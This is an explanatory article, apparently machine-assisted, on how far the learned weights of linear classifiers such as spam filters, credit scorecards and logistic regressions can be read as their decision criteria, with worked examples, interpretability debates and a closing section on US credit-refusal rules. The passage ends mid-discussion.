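# Whether the learned weights of a linear classifier can be read as its decision criteria

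## What does a linear classifier compute, and how does training set its weights?

A linear classifier assigns an input to a class by multiplying each number that describes the input by a fixed weight, adding the products and comparing the total with a cut-off. Mail filters and credit scorecards work this way, and so does the last step of many neural networks. The method is old and takes little computation. Unlike most machine learning models, a linear classifier has one weight for each input number, and anyone who has the model can print the list of weights.

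Textbooks encourage students to read that list as the classifier's criteria. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), for example, write in *Speech and Language Processing* that a weight represents how important its feature is to the decision. On this reading, if a mail filter has a large positive weight on the word "prize", then "prize" is one of its main grounds for calling a message spam. People who work with these models disagree about how far this reading is right, partly because "important" can mean several things. Telling those meanings apart first requires some arithmetic.

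### A filter with two words

Suppose a mail filter counts two words. Its first feature, x₁, is the number of times "prize" occurs in a message, and its second, x₂, is the number of times "meeting" occurs. (A feature is any single number that describes the input: a word count, an income, the brightness of a pixel.) The weight on "prize" is 2 and the weight on "meeting" is −1. There is also a constant, the bias, which enters the sum whatever the message contains; let it be −0.5. The score of a message is then

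score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and the filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold of zero.

A message with one "prize" and one "meeting" scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. A second "meeting" lowers the score to −0.5, and the message goes through. A message with neither word also goes through, because the bias alone gives it a score of −0.5. The bias and the threshold are interchangeable, since adding −0.5 and comparing with zero gives the same decisions as adding nothing and comparing with 0.5.

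With n features, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, or w·x + b for short, where w is the list of weights, x the list of features and b the bias. The classifier is called linear because the inputs that score exactly zero form a straight line on a graph with one axis per feature, or a flat plane when there are more than two features.

Many applications need a probability as well as a yes or no. The logistic function supplies one:

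p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The logistic function maps any score to a value p between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, the blocked message's score of 0.5 becomes 0.62, and a score of −0.5 becomes 0.38. Because p rises whenever the score rises, blocking when p > 0.5 is the same as blocking when the score is above 0.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a larger example, in which the classifier decides whether a film review is favourable. Its six features, with their values for one short review, are the number of words from a list of positive words (3), the number from a list of negative words (2), whether "no" occurs (1), the number of first- and second-person pronouns (3), whether there is an exclamation mark (0), and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). The textbook assumes weights of 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, and a bias of 0.1. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 7.5,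 −10, −1.2, 1.5, 0 and 2.93. Adding these and the bias gives a score of 0.833, so the probability that the review is favourable is 0.70. Somebody had to draw up the two word lists and decide to take the logarithm of the length before any weight existed. The formula is linear in its features, but a feature can be as complex as its designer likes. For example, it can combine two conditions, as in "the word is 'St.' and the word before it has a capital".

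With more than two classes, the classifier has a separate row of weights and a separate bias for each class, so each feature has one weight per class. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, a step known as softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-way version of the review example, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". It is therefore strong evidence against "neutral" but barely helps distinguish "positive" from "negative".

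### Numbers that people write and numbers that training sets

An office manager could have written the two-word filter without any data. The manager might give "prize" two points because the office had trouble with lottery frauds in the spring, give "meeting" minus one because colleagues write about meetings, and block any message that scores over half a point. The manager would have a reason for each number, and could explain why "meeting" counts for half as much as "prize", though the explanation might be poor.

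Lists like this are hard to maintain. Jurafsky and Martin point out that hand-written rules break as the data change, and that words interact in ways that are hard for a rule-writer to foresee ("love" means something else after "don't"). So most builders of classifiers now train them. They collect examples, label each with the correct class, choose the features and a measure of error, and run a program that adjusts the weights until the error is low. The builders have reasons for all of those choices, but the program computes the individual weights from the examples, so nobody had a reason for giving "meeting" a weight of −1.

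SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, combines hand-written rules with learned scores. Each rule tests a message for a sign of spam, and the message's score is the sum of the scores of the rules it triggers. This makes SpamAssassin a linear classifier whose features are all 0 or 1 and whose weights are the rules' scores. Training sets those scores. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, versions up to 3.0.0 used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate sets of scores, and later versions use a faster program, which Stern (2004) describes in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*. The genetic algorithm needed several hours on a high-end machine, while Stern's program needed about 15 seconds of processor time on an ordinary one.

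The settings of Stern's program show where human judgement enters. By default, the program makes 15 passes through the labelled mail. Because blocking a wanted message is worse than letting spam through, it adds extra copies of wanted messages to the training set, with more copies of those that trigger many rules. At the default setting, a wanted message that triggers three rules goes in seven times. This is a sensible policy, but the copies affect all the scores together through the total error. Finally, the program multiplies every weight by −threshold/bias to fit the scores to SpamAssassin's scale. With a threshold of 5, the two-word filter's weights of 2 and −1 would become scores of 20 and −10, and every message would keep the same verdict.

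Training can produce scores that look wrong. Apache's help page for the filter, *How are the scores assigned?*, discusses a case that puzzles users. One group of rules is based on the probability that a message is spam, estimated from its words alone. Training can give BAYES_80, the rule for a probability of around 80 per cent, a higher score than BAYES_99, the rule for about 99 per cent. No one assigning points by hand would give fewer for stronger evidence. The page explains that messages with a very high probability usually trigger other rules too, so training can lower the score of BAYES_99, which helps to avoid false alarms, and the total is still high enough. This explanation is plausible, but someone worked it out after training, and no one used it to set the score.

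People set a few numbers in the same system by hand. Some rules that consult outside blacklists have a score of 0, which switches them off, because the blacklists' owners ask for payment. Apache's score file also assigns 1 to any test it does not list. A user who sees a 0 or 1 in the configuration cannot tell from the number alone whether training produced it or a person typed it in.

### The perceptron rule, worked by hand

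The oldest training rule still in common use is simple enough to work through by hand. It comes from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt meant more as a model of the brain than as a device for recognising patterns. Light sensors fed a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, and these units fed a response unit through connections of adjustable strength. Training changed only the second set of connections, so the part that learned was a linear classifier with the association units' outputs as its features.

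*Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1961) describes a response unit that outputs +1 when the sum of its weighted inputs is above zero and −1 when it is below zero. The output is indeterminate when the sum is exactly zero. One of the book's several training procedures, called "error-corrective", leaves the weights unchanged after a correct response and changes them after a wrong one, in a direction determined by the error.

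In modern notation, each training example has a label of +1 or −1. If the label times the score is greater than zero, the classifier got the example right, and the rule leaves the weights unchanged. If the product is zero or less, the rule adds the example's features to the weights when the label is +1 and subtracts them when it is −1.

The two-word filter from earlier, now without a bias, starts with both weights at zero. It trains on three messages. A contains "prize" once and is spam, so A = (1, 0) with label +1. B contains both words and is also spam, so B = (1, 1) with label +1. C contains only "meeting" and is wanted mail, so C = (0, 1) with label −1. The program cycles through them in that order.

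| Pass | Message | Label | Score | Label × score | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | B = (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | C = (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | A = (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | B = (1, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | C = (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | (2, −1) |
| 3 | A = (1, 0) | +1 | 2 | 2 | (2, −1) |
| 3 | B = (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) |
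| 3 | C = (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | (2, −1) |

The third pass produces no errors, so training ends with weights of 2 and −1, the same as the filter's. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the rule always reaches such a set after a finite number of corrections. Otherwise, it never stops correcting.

The table also shows what the final weights are made of. A caused one correction, B caused one and C caused two. Each correction added or subtracted a whole message, so

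A + B − 2C = (1, 0) + (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (2, −1).

This holds for the perceptron rule generally. If the weights start at zero, they end up as a signed sum of the examples that caused errors, each counted once per error. The weight on "meeting" is −1 because B raised it by 1 once and C lowered it by 1 twice. It went from 0 to −1, back to 0, and then to −1 again.

Training on the messages in the order B, A, C takes five corrections instead of four. The weights again end at (2, −1), but now they are the sum 2B − 3C, and A never causes an error. Of the six possible orders, the three in which A comes before B give the earlier sum, and the other three give 2B − 3C. Someone who has only the two weights cannot tell which sequence of corrections produced them.

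*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) contrasts two theories of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded images, and a person who knew the code could use the stored traces to reconstruct what the organism had seen. In the second, which Rosenblatt adopted, the organism keeps only a preference for certain responses, held in the strength of connections, and no code exists for turning that preference back into the original experience. Rosenblatt was writing about nervous systems, but even the three-message filter behaves as the second theory describes.

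### What logistic regression and the support vector machine minimise

The perceptron rule stops at the first weights that classify every training example correctly, even if only barely. Two other common methods also take into account how clearly the classifier gets an example right.

Logistic regression minimises the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In Jurafsky and Martin's review example the classifier gave a probability of 0.70 to "favourable". If the review was favourable, the loss is 0.36; if it was not, the loss is 1.2. Training lowers the average loss by small steps. With labels of 1 and 0, each step adds to every weight the amount

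learning rate × (label − probability) × feature value

where the learning rate is a number that the programmer picks to control the size of the steps.

A single adjustment to a weight need not resemble a judgement about a word. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which all weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and a favourable review contains three positive and two negative words. The predicted probability starts at 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The weight for positive words rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, but the weight for negative words also rises, by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10, because the favourable review contains two of them. Unfavourable reviews will normally push it down later. As with the perceptron, weights that start at zero are a signed sum of training examples, but here every example contributes on every pass, in proportion to how far off its predicted probability was.

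The support vector machine instead uses the hinge loss. With labels of +1 and −1, an example's loss is zero if label × score is at least 1, and otherwise it is the shortfall from 1. Training also keeps the sum of the squared weights small, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For the three messages, again without a bias, C has zero loss only if the weight on "meeting" is −1 or lower. B has zero loss only if the two weights add up to at least 1, so the weight on "prize" must be at least 2. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (2, −1), the same pair as before. B and C, for which label × score is exactly 1, determine these weights and are called support vectors. For A, label × score is well above 1, so deleting A would not change the weights.

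The perceptron and the support vector machine agree here only because the data set is tiny. On the same three messages, logistic regression has a total log loss of 0.75 at weights (2, −1). Doubling the weights to (4, −2) keeps every message in the same class but makes the probabilities more extreme, which lowers the loss to 0.27. Doubling them again lowers it to 0.04. Whenever some set of weights separates the classes perfectly, a larger set always has a lower loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

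Regularisation prevents this by adding to the loss a penalty on the size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares times a constant. Training does not set the constant, so the designer has to choose it. CS231n's *Linear Classification Loss Visualization*, a demonstration from a Stanford course, lets students vary it. If the constant is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 at (2, −1) and 2 at (4, −2). The total loss is then 1.25 at the first and 2.27 at the second, so doubling the weights no longer reduces it. The support vector machine has a penalty of this sort built in. Stern's program for SpamAssassin has a cruder option, weight decay, which shrinks all the scores by a fixed factor before each pass and is off by default. The size of a trained weight therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the feature, and the penalty also affects how weight is divided among correlated features.

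### Four things a weight might reveal

Jurafsky and Martin say of their review classifier that negative words are "about twice as important as positive words", because the weight for negative words is −5.0 and the weight for positive words is 2.5. A similar claim about the −1 weight on "meeting" could be about any of four things. The first is dependence, meaning how the score changes when the count of "meeting" changes and the other inputs stay the same. The second is association, meaning whether "meeting", taken alone, appears more often in wanted mail than in spam. The third is why training set the weight to −1 rather than some other number. The fourth is what the feature stands for, which might be mail from colleagues or the habits of one particular office.

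## What do the weights state exactly?

Anyone can read dependence straight off the list of weights. In the two-word filter, one more "meeting" lowers the score by 1, whatever else the message contains. To see why, write out the score before and after feature j rises by an amount d while the other inputs stay the same, and subtract:

(w·x + wⱼd + b) − (w·x + b) = wⱼd

Everything except the changed feature cancels. This is arithmetic, so no new batch of mail could show it to be wrong.

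The list is also complete, because the classifier has no other component that could contain another criterion. Anyone who has the weights, the bias and the threshold can work out how the filter will classify any message. If a feature has a weight of zero, changing it alone cannot affect the output.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of simple models, adds that only linear models have the property that the same change in the inputs produces the same change in the output everywhere. A few trials therefore reveal the whole function. Suppose someone can see the filter's scores but not its weights. An empty message scores −0.5, a message with one "prize" scores 1.5, and a message with one "meeting" scores −1.5. Subtracting the first score from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1, which together with the first score fully determine the filter. With a hundred features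 it would take 101 trials. The same method doesn't work for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, because its behaviour in one region gives no information about another.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) states that a weight's sign gives the direction of a feature's influence and its size gives the degree. If influence means dependence, the claim about direction is right, but the claim about degree needs qualifying because a weight's size also reflects the scale of the score, the feature's unit and how the designer coded the feature.

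### What a unit of score means

A unit of score has a meaning of its own in logistic regression, but not in a classifier that only compares its score with a threshold. That is why Stern's program can rescale all of SpamAssassin's scores without changing a verdict.

The message with one "prize" and one "meeting" has a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.622 of being spam. Its odds are the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is not, which is 0.622/0.378, or about 1.65. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, the same as the score. In logistic regression the score is always the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, so each weight is the amount that one unit of its feature adds to the log-odds.

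The score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the score multiplies the odds. Another "prize" adds 2 to the score and multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. For this message, the odds rise from 1.65 to 12.2 and the probability rises from 0.62 to 0.92. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, as the online textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* points out.

Adding one unit to a feature multiplies the odds by the same factor for every input, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, by Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who learn that a risk model has a weight of 1.61 on some feature. Since 1.61 is about the natural logarithm of 5, one more unit of the feature multiplies each person's odds by 5. Alice's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.357 and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.625. If the lender treats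 a risk above 0.5 as high, the increase makes Bob high-risk but not Alice.

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the logistic curve with a straight line capped at 0 and 1. One more unit would then add 0.31 to either person's risk, giving 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. This is easier to use, but the probabilities differ from the original model's. Without such a change, the weight is exact in log-odds, a scale few borrowers think in.

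### Formulas for human judges

Psychologists have used the same kind of formula to describe people's judgments, but there a weight is much weaker evidence of the person's criteria. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave judges numerical profiles and looked for the weighted sum that best predicted their ratings. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.829 with Judge 18's. When both judges rated the same profiles again some days later, their ratings differed somewhat from the first set. After a correction for that inconsistency, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.91, which means the formula predicted all the consistent variation in Judge 15's ratings.

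Hoffman still declined to conclude that Judge 15 was adding up weighted numbers. One reason is that if X + Y predicts a judge's ratings, so does the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, because the two expressions are equal whenever the sum is not negative. We therefore can't tell from the ratings which of them the judge is using, if either. Hoffman called such a formula "paramorphic" because it matches the judge's ratings but leaves the underlying process open. The term comes from mineralogy. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite because the two have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures.

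The judges' own accounts did not establish whether the fitted weights described how they made their ratings. Hoffman asked them to divide 100 points among the pieces of information by how much each had mattered. Judge 18's points agreed well with weights derived from the regression. Judge 15's agreed less well, even though the formula fitted that judge's ratings perfectly. Another participant, Psychologist D, described an elaborate way of rating sociability, in which some test scores counted only in pairs and only at the extremes. A model with those complications correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91.

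A regression can even give a large weight to something the judge never saw. Hoffman observed that if a researcher added new measurements to the analysis after the judge had finished, some of them might well get substantial weights. Such models also do not always reproduce the judges' mistakes. *Man vs Model of Man* describes a diagnostic task in which the models were generally more valid than the people whose judgements had supplied the weights, so the models and the judges cannot have been doing the same thing.

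These doubts don't apply when the weights of a linear classifier are read as a description of the classifier itself. The filter uses its weights directly to compute each verdict, by multiplying, adding and comparing, so nobody had to infer them from its verdicts. The doubts do apply if someone treats the filter as a model of the people who labelled its training mail. It is then a paramorphic model of the kind Hoffman described, and a weight of −1 on "meeting" is no evidence that anyone in the office looked for that word.

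### Comparing one weight with another

Suppose a credit classifier has a weight of 0.00002 on annual income in dollars. An income of $40,000 adds 0.8 to the score. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead, the feature's value becomes 40 and the weight has to become 0.02, a thousand times larger, to add the same 0.8. No applicant's result changes, but income moves far up any ranking of features by weight.

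If training penalizes squared weights, retraining after the change of unit may produce a classifier that makes different decisions. To have the same effect on the score, the weight per thousand dollars must be a thousand times larger than the weight per dollar. Its penalty is then a million times larger, so training may shrink it.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for a widely used programming library, works through a real case. It predicts the wages of 534 people surveyed in 1985. The output is a number and not a class, but the weighted sum works in the same way. The largest weight is −0.117, for not belonging to a trade union. A year of education has 0.055, a year of experience 0.035 and a year of age −0.031. Union membership looks like the main factor, but it can change only from 0 to 1, while age varies over several decades.

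The tutorial also shows how easy it is to get a weight's units wrong. It gives the weight on education as 0.0547 dollars an hour for each year, but its code trains the model on the base-10 logarithm of the wage. Another year of education therefore multiplies the predicted wage by 10^0.0547, or about 1.13. That adds 67 cents to a wage of $5 and $2.68 to a wage of $20.

The usual remedy for unequal units is to standardise the weights by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its feature, which measures how widely the feature's values are spread. Standard deviations from the whole wage data set give weights of about 0.43 for experience, −0.36 for age, 0.14 for education and −0.05 for union membership (signed as before, for not belonging). This nearly reverses the original order. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) say in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application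 in Biomedicine* that if the features have been normalised in some such way, a larger weight undoubtedly means a larger contribution to the prediction.

A standardised weight depends on the group of people being scored as well as on the classifier, because the standard deviation is calculated from that group. If the same credit classifier serves one town where incomes have a standard deviation of $10,000 and another where they have one of $50,000, its standardised weight on income is 0.2 in the first town and 1.0 in the second. Standardised weights are therefore a reasonable measure of how much each feature typically moves the score in a given population, which is often what people want to know, but a poor measure of how much one more dollar changes the score.

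The weights of two features that share a unit can be compared without adjustment. For example, Jurafsky and Martin say that negative words are twice as important as positive ones, which is correct in the sense that one negative word moves a review's score twice as far as one positive word.

A category has no unit, but its weight depends on which category is chosen as the reference. The usual method gives a separate 0-or-1 feature to every category except the reference. *Logistic Regression* predicts whether a penguin is female, with body mass divided into light, regular and heavy, and light as the reference. The weight is 0.65 for regular penguins and −0.84 for heavy ones. The bias is 95.86, which is the score of a light penguin whose bill and flippers have a length of zero. If regular were the reference instead, the weight would be −0.65 for light penguins and −1.49 for heavy ones, the bias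 would rise by 0.65, and every prediction would stay the same.

Some programs keep a feature for every category. The wage model does this for occupations, and their weights add up to roughly zero, so each is relative to the average of the six. Managers have almost the same weight (0.0905) as men (0.0908), but the men's weight is relative to women. Relative to service workers, the managers' weight would be 0.18.

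A classifier with three or more classes has even more freedom. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-way review classifier, subtracting 4 turns the exclamation mark's weights for "positive", "negative" and "neutral" from 3.5, 3.1 and −5.3 into −0.5, −0.9 and −9.3. All three weights are now negative, and the probabilities are unchanged. If every class's score shifts by the same amount c, the factor e^c appears above and below the line in the softmax formula and cancels:

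e^(s₁+c) / (e^(s₁+c) + e^(s₂+c) + e^(s₃+c)) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

A designer can also do this for all the features at once, adding any list of numbers, one per feature, to the weights of every class without changing any output. Only the differences between classes have a meaning, such as the 0.4 by which an exclamation mark favours "positive" over "negative". A penalty on squared weights selects the version in which each feature's weights add up to zero across the classes, but it does so because that version has the smallest sum of squared weights.

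### How a sign can reverse

A weight in a two-class linear classifier gives the exact change in the score per unit increase in its input when the other inputs are held fixed, so it matters which other inputs the classifier has. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Some invented figures for 2,000 people show how this happens.

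| Group | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Healthy | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Among both frail and healthy people, the vaccinated caught flu less often. But frail people caught it far more often than healthy people, and they made up 80 per cent of the vaccinated and only 20 per cent of the unvaccinated, so flu was more common among the vaccinated overall.

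A logistic regression whose only feature is vaccination (1 for yes, 0 for no) has a weight equal to the difference between the two log-odds in the bottom row:

ln(164/836) − ln(92/908) = −1.63 + 2.29 = +0.66

If the designer adds frailty as a second feature and retrains the classifier, the weight on vaccination becomes about −0.56, the weight on frailty is +2.36, and the bias is −3.20.

Switching vaccination from 0 to 1 raises everyone's score by exactly 0.66 in the first classifier and lowers it by exactly 0.56 in the second. An insurer with only vaccination records would be right to expect more flu among the vaccinated people in this table, as the first classifier does. But neither weight should be read as a measurement of the vaccine's effect, since adding another feature, perhaps whether a person works in a hospital, could change the sign again.

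In the wage data, wage rises with age when the two are plotted alone, yet the weight on age is negative, at about 7 per cent less pay per year. According to the scikit-learn tutorial, the weight describes how wage varies with age when all the other features are held constant. In the five records that the tutorial prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages for all 534 people fit the same formula to within 0.01. The data therefore contain almost nobody who is a year older than someone else with the same education and experience. A person who works for another year gains a year of both age and experience, and the two weights nearly cancel, leaving about 1 per cent more pay. The weight on age still correctly describes how the model's output would change for someone who aged a year without gaining education or experience.

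### Rudin's case for readable models, and Lipton's doubts

For some purposes, it is enough to know exactly how a model's output depends on its inputs, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin bases a policy argument on this. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to the common practice in which an organisation uses a model too complicated to read, a "black box", and then trains a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the organisation could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case. A model that people can read from the start supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model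 computes.

Rudin discusses a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica built to explain the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Whether or not COMPAS depends on race, the weight on race is a property of ProPublica's model, just as a regression weight in Hoffman's example is a property of the psychologist's formula and not of the judge.

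One alternative that Rudin recommends is the scoring system, a linear classifier with a few small whole-number weights. One such system predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five yes-or-no conditions. For instance, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 per cent. Each risk is the logistic function of the total minus 1, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7. A learning algorithm chose both the conditions and the points, although a parole board might have drawn up such a list by hand.

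A judge can see that the list omits the seriousness of the current offence, and so knows to consider it separately. COMPAS omits it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this.

Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which brought significant improvements.

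Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton questioned the claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. In his view, "interpretable" covers several properties, three of which concern transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The two-word filter and the five-line scoring system are simulatable in principle, though experiments have to show whether people manage it in practice. A filter with a weight for every word in the dictionary is not simulatable, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large enough linear model. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) treats the weights of linear models as readable effects, but makes an exception for models with hundreds of features and complex interactions.

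Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Anonymous or heavily processed features rule this out, and Lipton notes that linear models often need processed features to come close to the accuracy of neural networks. Lipton also uses the flu example to warn that weights can seem intuitive and still be fragile.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. However, logistic regression has no finite solution on the three-message data set until the designer adds a penalty, so Lipton is slightly generous in granting linear models this property without argument. Where a proof applies, it guarantees that training will find the weights with the lowest loss, but it does not explain why "meeting" has the weight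 it does.

Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin asks for few features, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and accepts that no single definition of interpretability fits every field. Lipton's complaints about size and obscure inputs therefore hardly apply to the scoring system for prisoners. The complaint about signs does apply, because the points for age might change if the system's designers added a condition for having a job. A reader may conclude that being 40 or over lowers the score by one point, but not that growing older makes people law-abiding.

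Räz answers Lipton by distinguishing between understanding a model and using it to understand the world. On this view, fragile signs and engineered features hinder only the latter, and the function that the classifier computes remains easy to grasp. Large numbers of inputs do make a linear model harder to grasp, but this is true of every other kind of model too, so Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

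This works well for the flu classifiers, because each is clear as a function and the confusion starts when someone uses one to learn about vaccines. It works less well for engineered features. Someone who does not know what feature 37 measures can still multiply it by its weight, but cannot say what an applicant would have to change to get a higher score. Most people would call that a failure to understand the classifier as well as the world.

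A linear model's simple form can also make its weights misleading. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compared a linear logistic regression with a model made of many decision trees, using mortality data in which only age and body mass index should have mattered. As the true relationship became less linear, the linear model began to use irrelevant features because it could not fit the nonlinear effects of the relevant ones. The paper concludes that the tree model is preferable even when both are equally accurate, because its connection to the data is easier to interpret. The linear model's weights were still a correct record of what it computed, since its output did depend on the irrelevant features.

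## Which features decided one particular case?

Suppose a lender uses a linear classifier with three features: annual income in thousands of dollars, payments missed in the past two years, and years at the current address. The weights are 0.02, −0.8 and 0.1, the bias is −0.5, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. Carol earns $40,000, missed three payments and has lived at the same address for ten years. Dan earns $20,000, missed no payments and moved in last week. Their scores are

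Carol: 0.02 × 40 − 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = −1.1

Dan: 0.02 × 20 − 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.1

and the lender refuses both.

The same weights applied to Carol and Dan, and the largest was on missed payments. That weight might explain the decision about Carol, but not the one about Dan, who missed none. To explain one decision, we need the applicant's value for each feature as well as the weights.

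The next step is to multiply each weight by the applicant's value. Carol's products are 0.8, −2.4 and 1.0, which again point to missed payments. Dan's are 0.4, 0 and 0. The recent move surely hurt Dan, but nothing seems to count against Dan in these products, because zero years at the address gives a product of zero.

### Counting from a baseline

However, the choice of zero point is arbitrary. The lender could just as well record the year each applicant moved in. In 2026, the weight on that year would be −0.1 and the bias would be 202.1, and everyone would get the same score as before. But Dan's product for the address would change from 0 to −202.6.

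The remedy is to choose a baseline value r for each feature and count from there:

contribution = w(x − r)

The contributions of all the features add up to the applicant's score minus the score of someone with the baseline values, because the bias cancels. How the lender records the address no longer matters, because x and r shift together. If the average applicant has been at the same address for seven years, the contribution of Dan's address is 0.1 × (0 − 7) = −0.7 when the lender records years at the address and −0.1 × (2026 − 2019) = −0.7 when it records the year he moved in.

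Suppose the average applicant also earns $45,000 and has missed half a payment. Someone with these average values would score 0.7.

| Feature | Weight | Average | Carol's contribution | Dan's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.02 | 45 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 0.5 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | −1.8 | −0.8 |

Missed payments account for more than all of Carol's shortfall from the average. Dan's shortfall comes mostly from the recent move and partly from a low income. The feature with the largest weight helped Dan.

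A baseline of zero is sometimes reasonable. In the two-word mail filter, it means comparing a message with an empty one, and in SpamAssassin, with one that triggers no rules. With loans, it would mean comparing every applicant with someone who has no income and has just moved in, which few people would find useful.

### Shapley values for a linear model

Many programs that explain individual predictions report Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a classifier, the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

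The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, so the expected score is the average score. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. This change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, so the calculation covers every possible order (six for three features). A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all the orders.

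For a linear model with independent features, all the orders give the same answer. Until feature j is revealed, its expected share of the score is its weight times its average value, wⱼμⱼ. Afterwards its share is wⱼxⱼ. Nothing else in the sum moves, because with independent features the value of one gives no information about the others. The move is therefore

wⱼxⱼ − wⱼμⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

in every order, and so is the average. This is the contribution formula with r set to the average, so the table above also gives Carol's and Dan's Shapley values if the lender's three features are independent.

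Features are seldom independent in practice, and programs handle this in two ways. Some ignore the correlations and fill in each unknown feature from the whole population, even if this produces odd combinations. The formula then still holds. Others fill in the unknown features based on those already revealed, which can give credit to a feature with a weight of zero. Suppose Carol's file also contains the number of reminder letters, which always equals the number of missed payments, and the classifier has a weight of zero on it. Whichever of the two is revealed first lowers the expected score by 2.0, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over all orders, each gets −1.0, although changing the number of letters alone would not affect Carol's score.

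The formula also applies only to the score. Suppose a reference applicant has a score of 0 and two features each lower it by 1. In logistic regression, the first feature revealed lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27, and the second lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12. Each feature's effect on the probability therefore depends on the order, and averaging over both orders gives each feature a share of 0.19.

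### What American lenders must tell people they refuse

American law has in practice required a calculation of this kind for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 Senate report on the purpose of this duty. The senators expected lenders who had to explain their decisions to discriminate less, and they hoped applicants would learn why their credit status fell short, for example because they had recently moved to the area.

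Many lenders use a scorecard, a linear classifier that gives points for each factor and has a pass mark as its threshold. Comment 9(b)(2) of the official interpretations of Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out detailed rules for explaining refusals based on a scorecard. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes this passage in its *Comment for 1002.9*.

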